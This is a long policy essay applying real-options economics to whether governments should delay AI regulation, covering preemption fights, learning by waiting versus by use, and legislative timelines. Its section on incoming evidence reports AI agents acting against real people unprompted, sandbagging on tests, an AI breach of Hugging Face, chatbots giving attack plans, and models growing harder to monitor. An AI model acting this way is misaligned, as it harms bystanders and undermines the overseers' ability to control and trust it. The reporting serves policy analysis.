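In Pindyck's model, the damage per ton of emissions also changes smoothly. It can't jump from $20 to $200 overnight, so a government tracking it will see it reach $31 before it reaches $32, and a month's delay adds only a month's emissions. Some harms from AI, such as fraud, may build up gradually in the same way. Publishing the weights of a dangerous model is more like releasing decades of emissions at once.

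Finally, Pindyck's society never loses the power to adopt its policy. It can wait 50 years and still stop all future emissions for the same $2 billion. A government that waits to regulate AI might lose that power, for instance if AI companies became too strong to restrain.

Adding this risk to Pindyck's model has the same effect on g as raising the discount rate. With 20 percent volatility and a 10 percent chance each year of losing the power to act, the multiplier drops from 2 to about 1.4 and the trigger from $32 to about $23. If the chance is about 30 percent a year, the trigger falls to $20, and society should adopt the policy today.

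## Does leaving AI unregulated count as waiting?

The society Pindyck describes can wait as long as it likes and still adopt its policy later. Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, an essay for the American Enterprise Institute, argues that governments are in a similar position with AI. He is responding to the pacing problem, the common worry that AI companies move fast while governments move slowly. Most people who worry about this want governments to pass laws faster. Rinehart thinks it is often better for governments to stay behind, because a government that changes its rules for every new technology risks getting them wrong.

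He borrows his argument from finance, saying that regulators hold a "regulatory real option". If they don't act on AI this year, they can still use their authority later, when they know where the problems are. Anyone assessing a new rule should therefore count the flexibility regulators lose by adopting it, just as the widget firm had to count the loss of its option to wait.

Existing law strengthens the argument. Rinehart counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other governance documents that bear on AI. He also points to consumer protection law, product recall powers and court cases on algorithmic discrimination. If a bank's software rejects loan applicants because of their race, they can sue under laws that predate the software. For harms like this, a legislature may lose little by waiting to pass a new statute.

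### Who is waiting?

The valley planner can wait safely because no one else can develop the valley in the meantime. When a legislature shelves an AI bill, it postpones only its own decision. Companies continue to train and release models and sign contracts for data centers, and some of their decisions, such as publishing a model's weights, can't be reversed.

In Pindyck's model, factories also keep emitting while society waits, but the delay never makes the policy harder to adopt or more expensive. With AI, what developers do during the wait can change both how much harm a later law could prevent and how much it would cost.

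People who recommend waiting on AI can mean any of three courses, which have different effects.

| Course | What it keeps open | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| **Halt:** the government stops developers from training more capable models | Whether those models should exist, and on what terms | The models' benefits during the halt, and anything people would have learned by building them |
| **Unchanged law:** development continues and the government does nothing new | What law to pass later, and what developers may try | The chance to prevent harms that become permanent in the meantime |
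| **Monitored development:** development continues while the government gathers information | The same choices as unchanged law, with better information for making them | The same chance to prevent permanent harms, plus the cost of gathering the information |

Only a halt leaves the technology roughly where it was, as preserving the valley does. Rinehart instead defends leaving the law unchanged. California's disclosure law, SB 53, is closer to monitored development, but it is still regulation, so a legislator who votes against every AI bill also votes against one way of learning more.

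### When a cost of delay justifies acting early

A legislature that waits to pass a law loses the chance to prevent harm this year, much as someone with an option to buy a share misses the dividends paid while she waits. Only people who own the share receive dividends. If it pays none, she gains nothing by using the option before it expires, but a large enough dividend makes it worth buying the share early.

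Suppose a law would cost an unrecoverable 10 and would prevent harm worth either 0 or 30, with equal probability. Passing it today is worth 15 − 10 = 5 on average. If the legislature first learns how bad the harm is and passes the law only if it is needed, it gains 20 half the time, or 10 on average, so it should wait.

Suppose that developers take steps during the wait that no later law can undo. If these steps make a fifth of the harm impossible to prevent, the late law prevents 24 instead of 30, and waiting is worth 7. If they make a third impossible to prevent, waiting is worth 5, the same as acting today. If the share is more than a third, the legislature should act now, even if it is certain to learn the truth by waiting.

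The legislature usually can't be certain that it will learn the truth. Suppose the loss is still a fifth, but the chance of learning under unchanged law is only 50 percent. If the legislature learns nothing, it will pass the law late, for an average gain of 2. Unchanged law is then worth 4.5, slightly less than acting today. But if the government can raise the chance of learning to 90 percent by spending 0.5 on testing and research, monitored development is worth 6 after that expense, more than acting today.

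A halt would keep all of the harm preventable. With the same research, it would be worth 9, minus the benefits people lose by going without the new models, so it beats monitored development only if those lost benefits are below 3. If the halt also cut the chance of learning from 90 to 50 percent, they would have to be below 1. These figures are invented, and different ones could change the ranking, so calling all three options "waiting" hides most of what people need to argue about.

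*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) makes a similar comparison in a model of a firm deciding whether to install AI. The firm can install it now, wait to see how the technology develops, or pay for a small pilot that builds its own skills before it decides. More uncertainty makes both waiting and the pilot more valuable, so uncertainty alone doesn't justify the pilot. The pilot is better than waiting exactly when the expected value of the skills it builds exceeds its cost. A government choosing between unchanged law and monitored development could apply the same test. Waiting is free for the firm in the model, but a government that wants to be able to regulate later may have to pay for expert staff in the meantime.

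### Does a legislature hold a true option?

Adner and Levinthal (2004), in *What Is Not a Real Option*, warn against calling a series of investments a "real option" merely because the decisions come one after another. Tewari summarizes their conditions for a real option as a credible right, a bounded loss and a meaningful later decision. Rinehart's regulatory option meets these conditions for some harms but not others.

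Congress keeps its legal authority over AI even if it doesn't use it, but using it later is harder than exercising a stock option. The owner of an option can use it whenever she likes, at a price fixed in advance, while Congress needs a majority in both chambers and usually the president's signature. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The cost of a rule isn't fixed either, since it may cost companies far more once they have built products around the practice it forbids. Agencies that enforce existing law have a more credible option to act later, because they don't need a new bill.

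Unlike the buyer of a stock option, who can lose only what she paid for it, a legislature that waits has no guaranteed limit on what can be lost. Courts and product recalls can limit the damage from biased lending software or a faulty device, but they can do little about a catastrophe after it has happened. Rinehart replies that for existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival, "detection is more important than prevention", but detecting a danger helps only if someone can then stop it.

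The FRONTIER Act would let the secretary of commerce suspend the development or use of a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and would expire after 90 days unless the secretary made a new finding. This power is much closer to a true option than a shelved bill is, because officials would have the right to take a specified action and might never need to use it. Congress would have to pass a law to create this power, so passing no AI bills does not always keep the most choices open.

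An option also needs a point at which its owner decides whether to use it. Adner and Levinthal argue that when a firm's own exploration keeps changing the choices available to it, it has no clear occasion to abandon a project. The supposed option is then hard to distinguish from path dependence, in which earlier steps shape later ones without a new decision. In a reply to critics, *Real options and real tradeoffs* (2004), they contrast investments that give access to a known set of next steps with experiments that reveal new possibilities.

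AI development keeps producing new possibilities. A legislature that postponed a chatbot bill in 2023 now has to consider software agents that work for hours without supervision, and it may decide it needs more time to study those too. Its delay would be more like an option if it set a date for a vote or named an event that would trigger one.

Rinehart's argument is therefore sound for familiar harms that agencies and courts can already handle, but weak for large, sudden harms that existing law doesn't cover.

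### How defenders of waiting can reply

Developers can also reverse course, since a company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw or retrain it. Much of what happens during the wait therefore isn't permanent. Firms may delay for their own reasons too. In Tewari's model, faster expected progress can lead a firm to put off installing AI, because a system built around today's models might capture little of the later improvement. Rinehart adds that the regulator's option to act later makes companies uncertain about future rules, and by the logic of Dixit and Pindyck, uncertainty can make them postpone investments they couldn't recover.

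These points weaken the claim that the industry makes irreversible commitments every day the legislature does not act. But Tewari's model describes firms that use AI, and it leaves out competition by design. A developer that expects a rival to release first has less reason to hold back.

Critics can also object that a halt isn't waiting. The government would need a law, inspectors and penalties to enforce it, so it would already have intervened. Some losses from a halt would be permanent. If a new model would have helped find a drug a year sooner, patients who died during that year would never benefit. A general rule that large, irreversible changes must wait for more information would have held up the industrial revolution. These are good objections to treating a halt as neutral, but they are much weaker against disclosure rules or emergency powers, which let development continue.

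Supporters of early rules tend to use today's technology as the baseline, while opponents tend to use today's law. The choice of baseline doesn't settle which course is better. In the example, acting today is worth 5, leaving the law unchanged is worth 4.5, and monitored development is worth 6, whichever course people call "doing nothing". The baseline can still affect who has to produce evidence when evidence is thin, but each side needs a separate reason for putting that burden on the other.

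### Preemption as a commitment not to act

A federal bar on state AI laws, called preemption, takes away from states the flexibility that Rinehart wants regulators to keep, though it may look like an extension of the case for waiting. A state that passes no AI law this year can pass one next year, unless Congress has barred it from doing so.

The clearest example is a clause in the 2025 federal budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models" for ten years, according to a text from the New York State Senate. It would have applied to existing and future laws. The US Senate removed the clause by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025. Supporters then tried to revive the idea in the annual defense bill. A group of House members objected in a November letter (Office of Rep. Matsui, 2025), noting that there were "no meaningful federal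 protections in place".

The moratorium would have left Congress free to repeal the clause or pass federal rules at any time. But it would have blocked the state legislatures that had been most willing to act, and restoring their power would have required another act of Congress. Ten years is also a long time for such a ban, since a frontier model becomes ordinary within about a year.

Preemption may still be worthwhile. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), points to conflicting state laws on online safety. Some require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they could use to do so. He warned that such conflicts burden small businesses most and could drive some services out of a state, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). The CCIA estimates that preemption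 would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that about $561 billion of that would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and notes that the figure rests on the association's own assumptions.

These are arguments that state laws cost too much, and those costs have to outweigh the flexibility that states would lose. Congress would also lose information. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, told the same panel that states are "laboratories of democracy" whose experiments give federal lawmakers examples to build on.

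Preemption removes less flexibility when federal rules replace the state ones. As introduced in July 2026, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers in only three areas, all of which the bill itself regulates: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect minors and enforce their general laws. But if the federal rules in those three areas proved too weak, states could not add to them. Bullock (2026) argues in *Congress Should Do Something* that another proposal, the Great American AI Act, is the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed but would be harmful overall because it would preempt so much state law.

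Lawmakers can limit that risk by giving the bar an end date. A draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Fiefia thinks even that is too long, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI." Lawmakers could also set a federal floor, which would override weaker state laws and leave stronger ones in force. Trahan took this approach in a revised summary of the FRONTIER Act on November 19. A floor lets states respond to bad news by tightening their rules, but it gives companies less of the uniformity they want, and someone would have to decide which state laws count as stronger.

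As of early December 2026, Congress has not passed a general bar on state AI laws, and the full text of Trahan's revised bill has not appeared. The administration has tried to restrain the states by other means, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). A December 2025 executive order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to preempt state law.

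Colorado replaced its AI law with a milder one in May, before any court had ruled on challenges to the original from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect the patchwork of state laws to survive that change, though they think a federal standard could follow.

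## Do we learn about AI's harms by waiting or by using it?

The valley planner learned whether the plant was useful without having to build anything. Economists disagree about whether we can learn about AI's harms the same way, and the answer can reverse their advice. Learning by waiting means gaining information as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology more widely, while learning by doing means gaining it only by developing or deploying the technology further.

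We probably learn about AI's harms both by waiting and by using it, and *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) includes both kinds of learning in one model. Two earlier models each assume only one kind, which makes it easier to see how much the assumption matters.

### When time alone reveals the harm

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy of many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a "disaster". If it does, sectors that have switched will want to go back, but some won't be able to. Their example is secondary schools, which may be unable to give up chatbots even after it becomes clear that students are learning less.

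Acemoglu and Lensman assume, for simplicity, that the timing of the disaster doesn't depend on how many sectors have switched to the new technology. They defend this by saying that people can gradually recognize many misuses of a technology before it is widespread.

A planner acting for society as a whole should let a sector switch when

αN − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − g_O) − (α − δ)N/(ρ − g_N)].

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in their example |
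|---|---|---|
| N, O | Quality of the new and old technologies | Equal at the start |
| α | How well the new technology suits the sector | 1 |
| μ | Current probability that a disaster is coming at all | 20% at the start |
| λ | Yearly chance that it strikes, if it is coming | 5% |
| η | Chance that a sector can't switch back | 50% |
| δ | Yearly damage after a disaster, as a multiple of N | 1 to 5, depending on the sector |
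| ρ | Discount rate | 4% |
| g_O, g_N | Yearly growth of the old and new technologies | 2%, and either 2.6% or 3.8% |

The left side is the extra output the sector gains this year by switching. On the right, μλη is the chance that a disaster strikes this year and traps the sector, and the expression in brackets is the loss from being trapped. O/(ρ − g_O) is the present value of the output the sector would have produced with the old technology. (α − δ)N/(ρ − g_N) is the present value of its output minus the damage it does while trapped. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the damage is at least as large as the output, so this second value is zero or negative, and subtracting it leaves the loss the same or makes it larger.

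In year 30 of the example, with the new technology growing at 2.6 percent, it yields about 1.20 for every 1 from the old technology, so a sector gains 0.20 a year by switching. After 30 years without a disaster, the probability that one is coming has dropped to about 5 percent, and the chance that one strikes this year and traps the sector is 0.13 percent. If the damage would be twice the sector's output, a trapped sector would lose 136. The expected loss is then 0.18, which is less than the 0.20 gain, so the sector should switch. If the damage would be three times its output, a trapped sector would lose 221. The expected loss is then 0.29, which is more than the gain, so the sector should wait.

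### Why adoption starts slowly

Each year without a disaster lowers by about 5 percent the odds that one is coming, and the planner lets more sectors switch to the new technology as she grows more confident. With growth of 2.6 percent, no sector switches until about year 18. Half have switched by year 35 and all by year 43.

Adoption speeds up because each time the probability of a disaster halves, a planner can accept about twice as much potential damage. Damage in the example is spread evenly between one and five times output, so raising the limit from one to two admits a quarter of the sectors, while raising it from two to four admits half. The new technology's growing lead adds to the acceleration. This result depends on how sectors differ. Acemoglu and Lensman's *Online Appendix* (2024) finds that if sectors differ in how much they gain from the technology, rather than in potential damage,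 learning tends to make adoption slow down over time.

The dates depend on inputs that Acemoglu and Lensman stress are uncertain. They set the starting probability at 20 percent, double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to allow for lesser misuses. They assume an average wait of 20 years for a disaster and an even chance of being trapped.

### Why faster progress can call for slower adoption

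If the new technology grows at 3.8 percent instead of 2.6 percent, full adoption should come around year 59 instead of year 43. This is the paper's most surprising result, since a better technology would seem worth adopting sooner.

The paper gives two reasons for adopting a technology more slowly when it is improving quickly. First, a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, so faster improvement also makes the potential damage grow faster. Second, most of the benefits of a quickly improving technology lie far in the future, so a short delay gives up relatively little. As the technology's growth rate approaches the discount rate, adoption falls to zero.

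The example magnifies the effect because 3.8 percent is close to the 4 percent discount rate. Damage of 1 a year that grows forever at 2.6 percent has a present value of about 71. If it grows at 3.8 percent, the present value is 500. The gap would be much smaller if trapped sectors could get out after a few decades. The faster technology also starts to spread earlier, around year 9, because it overtakes the old one sooner. Its adoption falls behind the slower technology's only from about year 22.

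The result also holds only if the damage is large and grows with capability. If the damage is smaller than the sector's output, faster growth calls for faster adoption. The same is true if the damage is a fixed amount, and adoption is then much quicker overall. Acemoglu and Lensman think growing damage is the more natural assumption for AI because, for instance, a better model would write better disinformation. But a better model might also be easier to control, which would weaken the link between capability and damage.

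Without regulation, firms would adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. In one illustration, a sector that could do damage worth four times its output bears only half of that damage. All sectors then switch to the technology by about year 31, roughly 12 years too soon. A tax on use could correct this if officials set a separate rate for each sector. Acemoglu and Lensman show that if officials can't do this, temporarily banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors can still be better than doing nothing.

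These are limits on using AI. In the model, the technology improves at the same rate however few sectors adopt it. The model therefore supports keeping AI out of, say, power stations for some years, but it does not directly support halting the training of new AI models.

### When only use reveals the harm

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes that using AI reveals its harms, instead of assuming that time does. His planner chooses how widely to adopt AI in each of two periods. If AI is harmful, her chance of finding out in the first period equals the share of the economy that adopts it, so she learns nothing if there is no adoption. Gans calls learning that comes with time "lab learning".

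Suppose that in each period, full adoption brings a benefit of 1 and, if AI is harmful, damage of 3. The planner values next period's results at 0.9 times this period's. Let p be the probability that AI is harmful. If she could never learn whether it is, she should adopt AI only when the expected damage, 3p, is less than 1, so p must be below one third.

Now suppose she learns by using AI and can withdraw it after the first period. Full adoption yields 1 − 3p on average in the first period. In the second, she keeps AI only if it has proved safe, which is worth 0.9(1 − p) today. The total is positive if p is below 49 percent. When p is between 33 and 49 percent, she expects AI to do more harm than good in the first period, but she should still adopt it everywhere to learn whether it is safe.

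If she can't withdraw it, every sector that adopts in the first period keeps AI in the second, harmful or not. Full adoption is then right only up to about 21 percent. From there to about 37 percent she should adopt partially, with a share of

½ + (1 − 3p)/(3.6p).

Above 37 percent, she shouldn't adopt AI at all. The best share drops straight from 41 percent to zero, because she would learn too little from a smaller rollout to justify its expected damage.

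| Probability of harm | Best first-period adoption if reversible | Best first-period adoption if irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Full | Full |
| 25% | Full | 78% |
| 33% | Full | 50% |
| 37% | Full | 42% |
| 40% | Full | None |
| 50% | None | None |

These figures follow from the payoffs in Gans's January 2024 draft. Two of the draft's formulas contain errors, and would give 90 percent instead of 49 percent, and 42 percent instead of 37 percent. The corrected thresholds weaken his case for fast adoption but don't overturn it. In the published version, Gans (2025) still concludes that learning by doing generally favors faster adoption, especially if adoption is reversible.

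Irreversibility makes an optimistic planner more careful and can make a pessimistic one bolder. A planner who could never learn would adopt AI everywhere at 25 percent and nowhere at 35 percent. One who can learn holds back on about a fifth of the economy at 25 percent and tries AI in nearly half of it at 35 percent.

### How good would a laboratory have to be?

Gans also adds laboratory learning to his two-period model. If adoption is reversible, this learning doesn't change the first-period decision. The planner still adopts AI when p is below 33 percent, because she can withdraw it if the laboratory finds harm.

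When adoption is irreversible, learning by using AI and learning by waiting can lead to very different choices. If the probability of harm is 30 percent and harm can be discovered only through use, the planner should adopt AI in 59 percent of the economy, for an expected total of 0.28. If a laboratory is instead certain to find any harm within one period, she should adopt no AI until then, for an expected total of 0.63.

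The laboratory doesn't need to be that good, however. With these numbers, one with a 35 percent chance of detecting a real harm would leave her as well off as the large rollout, because the harms it missed would do no more damage than experimenting on more than half the economy. The comparison leaves out the cost of running the laboratory and assumes that a laboratory could in principle detect the harm.

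*Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of Gans's study, doubts that we would learn about many of the harms in the public debate by waiting. It argues that people who want a pause have to show that we would learn something during it.

### Testing on a few people first

In Gans's model, a trial covering 1 percent of the economy has only a 1 percent chance of exposing a harm. Much of the case for a large rollout depends on that assumption. If the trial were certain to reveal the harm, the planner should go straight to full adoption only when p, the probability of harm, is below 33 percent, even if adoption is reversible. At almost any higher probability, she should run the trial first.

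Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) model this possibility in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. A developer can release a system to everyone or begin with a beta test on a limited group of people. The chance of learning something rises with the size of the group, but each additional user raises it by less. In one version of their formula, a test on a million people would be certain to produce information, a test on 250,000 would have a 50 percent chance, and a test on 10,000 would have a 10 percent chance.

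When the expected harm is small compared with the benefit, the best policy is to release the system immediately. When the harm is relatively large, the regulator should require a test of limited size, then approve or withdraw the system depending on the result. The test should be larger if the information is more valuable, and smaller if each extra user brings more expected harm to other people. Developers in the model also run tests when they seriously doubt their product, but they test on too many people because they ignore most of the harm to outsiders and tend to be optimistic about the risk.

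Guerreiro and colleagues prefer required testing to taxes because developers and governments disagree about the danger. A tax on actual damage won't deter a developer who thinks its system is harmless. The government could tax expected harm in advance, but to set the right rate it would have to know what each developer believes, and developers would exaggerate their worry to pay less. The government doesn't need to know developers' beliefs to limit the number of users.

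The paper's example of a company choosing to test this way is Project Glasswing, a restricted release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model in April 2026. The paper reports that when it was first presented, many people found it implausible that a firm would limit a release to learn about risks to society. Glasswing shows that a firm will sometimes do so, but one case can't show that firms will do it often enough or limit access to a small enough group.

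Testing has no value in the irreversible version of their model, where the regulator allows systems whose expected benefits exceed their expected harms and forbids the rest. But they represent irreversibility by giving the second period no weight, which makes the decision now or never and removes the option to wait that Arrow and Fisher were trying to value. In practice, a company can often stop a small test on its own servers even if it could never reverse a general release, and such a test would still be useful. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans similarly favors small experiments over a pause while harms can still be contained.

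A policy can also combine testing before approval with learning afterwards. In *Regulation with Experimentation*, Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani analyze the general problem of how much a regulator should learn before allowing an activity and how much afterwards, when it may still withdraw permission.

### Which harms fit which model?

Everyday harms fit Gans's model best. Nobody can find out in a laboratory how many translators will lose their jobs, or whether voters will stop believing genuine videos. A laboratory can measure a system's direct effect on its user, but many social harms depend on how people adapt to it. Gans points out that generative AI might discourage students at first, by making their work harder to assess, and later give them better ways to learn. A short study could measure only the discouragement and lead a government to block something useful. Conversely, a social media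 algorithm could look harmless in a short test but change people's behavior once millions use it.

Some of these harms are also hard to undo, so the more cautious half of Gans's table applies. The schools that Acemoglu and Lensman worry about are an example. A school system could give chatbots to a third of its schools and compare the results before going further. It would learn most of what it needed about students' reading and writing, but it would miss effects that appear only when every school has chatbots, such as employers no longer trusting grades.

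Learning about a technology's harms by using it works well only if someone can act on the lesson. Society has sometimes switched away from a harmful technology after learning this way. In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (2024), Gans notes that governments moved industry away from leaded gasoline and from the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer. Switching away from gasoline cars has been harder. People knew for decades that they polluted more than electric ones, but large numbers of drivers have begun to switch only recently.

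Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption fits dangerous capabilities better. Testers can ask a model to find flaws in software or to help design a biological weapon without putting it on sale. Guerreiro and colleagues mention red-teaming, in which experts look for such weaknesses, as another way to find risks before release. These tests can show what a model can do, but they are less useful for predicting how many people will misuse it or how well others will defend themselves. Somebody also has to build the model before it can be tested, which a training ban would prevent.

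A catastrophe that happens once fits neither model well. Information is valuable to Gans's planner because she can withdraw AI after one bad period and avoid a second. If the first bad period does nearly all the damage, she learns that AI is harmful too late to prevent most of the harm. Gans mainly considers harms with precedents in earlier information technology, such as misinformation, job losses and cyberattacks, and his argument for speed shouldn't be applied to human extinction.

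In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the planner can avoid all the damage if the disaster strikes before any sector has switched to the new technology. That makes sense when the "disaster" is a discovery about harmful uses. But an AI system can't cause a catastrophe while nobody is running it, so ten years without one under a ban would be no evidence that the system was safe. Ten years of use without a catastrophe would be better evidence, though mainly about the models people had been using. The planner also becomes more confident that the technology is safe with each year that passes without a disaster, even as the technology becomes more capable. But a new frontier AI model may be dangerous because it can do things its predecessors couldn't.

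*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) allows for this by letting safety knowledge lose value as capability advances. It asks whether developers should add a period of safety research now or after their models have become stronger. Stronger models may make the research more productive, and later findings have less time to go out of date. But if developers postpone the research, they go without its protection in the meantime, and pausing for it may be more dangerous once the models are stronger. Postponing can be worthwhile only if stronger models make the research more productive and the earlier findings would have lost value. Otherwise, developers should do the research first.

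## Will the information come in time to be used?

Putting off a law to learn more helps only if the information arrives, it bears on the decision, and the legislature acts on it while the choice is still open.

Waiting loses much of its value if there is even modest doubt that evidence will arrive, that legislators will heed it, and that they will act in time. In the earlier example, a law costs 10 and prevents harm worth either 0 or 30, with equal chances. Passing it today was worth 5, and waiting was worth 10 if the legislature was certain to learn the truth and act in time. Suppose instead that the legislature will pass the law later only in response to evidence of harm. If the harm is real, there is an 80 percent chance that the evidence arrives, then an 80 percent chance that legislators heed it, then an 80 percent chance that they finish in time. Waiting is now worth 5.1, barely more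 than acting today. At 70 percent each, it is worth 3.4.

### What a legislator in 2024 did not know

Some of the information has arrived. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, was about a year old. Its first general account of its results, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, appeared in December 2025 and covered more than 30 systems. The models had improved rapidly at attacking and defending computer systems, and they far surpassed PhD-level experts in parts of chemistry and biology, according to MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025). Testers could still get around the safeguards of every model they tried.

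The institute had less to report about models misbehaving on their own. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) explains that models could deliberately do badly on a test when prompted, but there was not yet evidence that they would do so, or try to copy themselves, spontaneously. A different kind of misbehavior emerged within months. In August 2026 the institute disclosed that AI agents in one of its own hacking tests had taken sustained action against real people without being asked to. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes this as one of several such incidents across the industry.

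*Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) reports two more findings, both from the autumn. Investigators from the US Government Accountability Office pretended to be planning attacks and asked four leading chatbots for help. The chatbots gave them usable plans for bombing a target and attacking the power grid, in less than 12 hours each. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace, mostly because AI was doing more of the work.

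People still disagree about where this leads. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member whom Kornbluh quotes, sees "a meaningful risk" of an AI takeover within six to twelve months. Others doubt that AI can yet do the open-ended research that runaway improvement would require. It is also unclear how much a chatbot's plan helps someone who still has to carry it out. Legislators now know far more than they did in 2024 about what models can do, but not much more about how likely a catastrophe is.

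### Most forecasters expected too little

AI advances have also come sooner than most people expected. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of results. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, while company leaders slightly overestimated it.

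Todd's own forecasts were among the bolder ones. In 2025 he estimated that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030. The score was already 40 percent at the end of 2025 and reached 94 percent by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. AI appears to have solved one in September 2026, though the proof has not yet been formally validated.

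Todd's comparison about task length may be the most useful one for a legislature deciding how long it can wait. Most forecasters expected that by the end of 2026 AI would reliably complete software tasks that take a skilled person three hours. AI reached that level in April. A government that had planned around the usual forecast would have had eight months less than it expected, which is two-thirds of the time California's SB 53 took from introduction to taking effect.

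Forecasters have sometimes overestimated the pace of AI progress, as in *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, put measured progress at about 65 percent of the pace they had predicted, and later at about 75 percent. Most forecasters, including Todd, were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output. Most of the misses Todd counts concern test scores and revenue, which are easier to measure than harm. Still, a government can't assume that it has as long as the experts think.

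Later evidence may not be clearer, either. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a study from the UK institute, finds that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee, in some respects faster than the institute had anticipated. If that continues, a government may learn less from a safe-looking test result in 2028 than it would from the same result today. In the valley example, waiting wasn't worthwhile if the news was right less than about 73 percent of the time.

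### News that would change no one's vote

Evidence can arrive on time and still be useless, like the unreliable survey of the valley, if it could not change the decision. In the example above, a legislature should pass the law if it puts the chance of serious harm above one third. If it puts the chance at 50 percent, and a year of research could move that only to 40 or 60 percent, it may as well pass the law now. If it starts at 20 percent, and research could move that only to 10 or 30 percent, it should drop the bill rather than wait.

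Supporters of a proposal to wait can check it by writing down what they would do under each possible result. A higher FrontierMath score, for instance, does little to help a senator decide whether outside audits are worth their cost unless she has determined beforehand what score would change her vote.

American politics in 2026 offers discouraging examples. In April, on the day Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was too dangerous to release, Representatives Trahan and Obernolte drafted a bill to require safety tests. Five months later the bill had made no progress, according to Parekh (2026), *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights*, a summary of *New York Times* reporting. During the summer, OpenAI's systems breached Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Representative Ted Lieu responded with a bill to require a "kill switch" but could not find enough support.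 President Trump called AI safety risks a "hoax".

Trump says he opposes regulation because it would hurt innovation and give ground to China. More reports of misbehaving agents don't address that objection, but evidence about how much rules burden American developers, or how far behind Chinese developers are, might. People who want the government to wait for better evidence therefore need to ask what evidence the opponents of regulation within it would accept, which may not include research on AI safety.

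The incidents may still have had some effect, because news that doesn't persuade a president can persuade voters and, through them, influence the next Congress. In September, VandeHei (2026) wrote in *Behind the Curtain* that public anger could soon force changes of mind that had been unthinkable two months earlier. But waiting for an election takes longer than waiting for a test result, and the extra delay weakens the case for waiting.

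The forecasts governments can get also differ from the ones they need. AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. But *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional questions among the remaining challenges, such as how one party's victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. Choosing a policy depends on conditional questions. A legislator wants to know how much a licensing law would reduce the chance of a disaster, and she can't learn that from even a very accurate forecast of next year's models.

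### How long a law takes

New information about a danger is useful to a legislature only if it arrives early enough to pass and enforce a law before the danger becomes permanent. A homeowner has the same problem if a tree surgeon is coming to inspect a tree on Friday, a gale is due the following Wednesday, and the fellers need two weeks' notice. Even if the tree surgeon finds that the tree is unsafe, the fellers can't remove it before the gale.

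| Law | Introduced | Enacted | Enforceable against frontier developers | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | April 2021 | Mid-2024 | August 2026 | About 63 months |
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | About 12 months |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | About 22 months |

The EU did not spend all five of those years on frontier AI, because the original proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models. The Council and the Parliament added one later. Its rules have applied since August 2025, but the EU could not fine model providers for breaking them until August 2026. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the last rules for "high-risk" uses will not apply until August 2028. The EU postponed the high-risk rules in 2026, partly because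 the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow had missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Only one standard had appeared by October 2026. Raposo (2026) objects in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the postponement allowed more time but left the rules' excessive demands in place.

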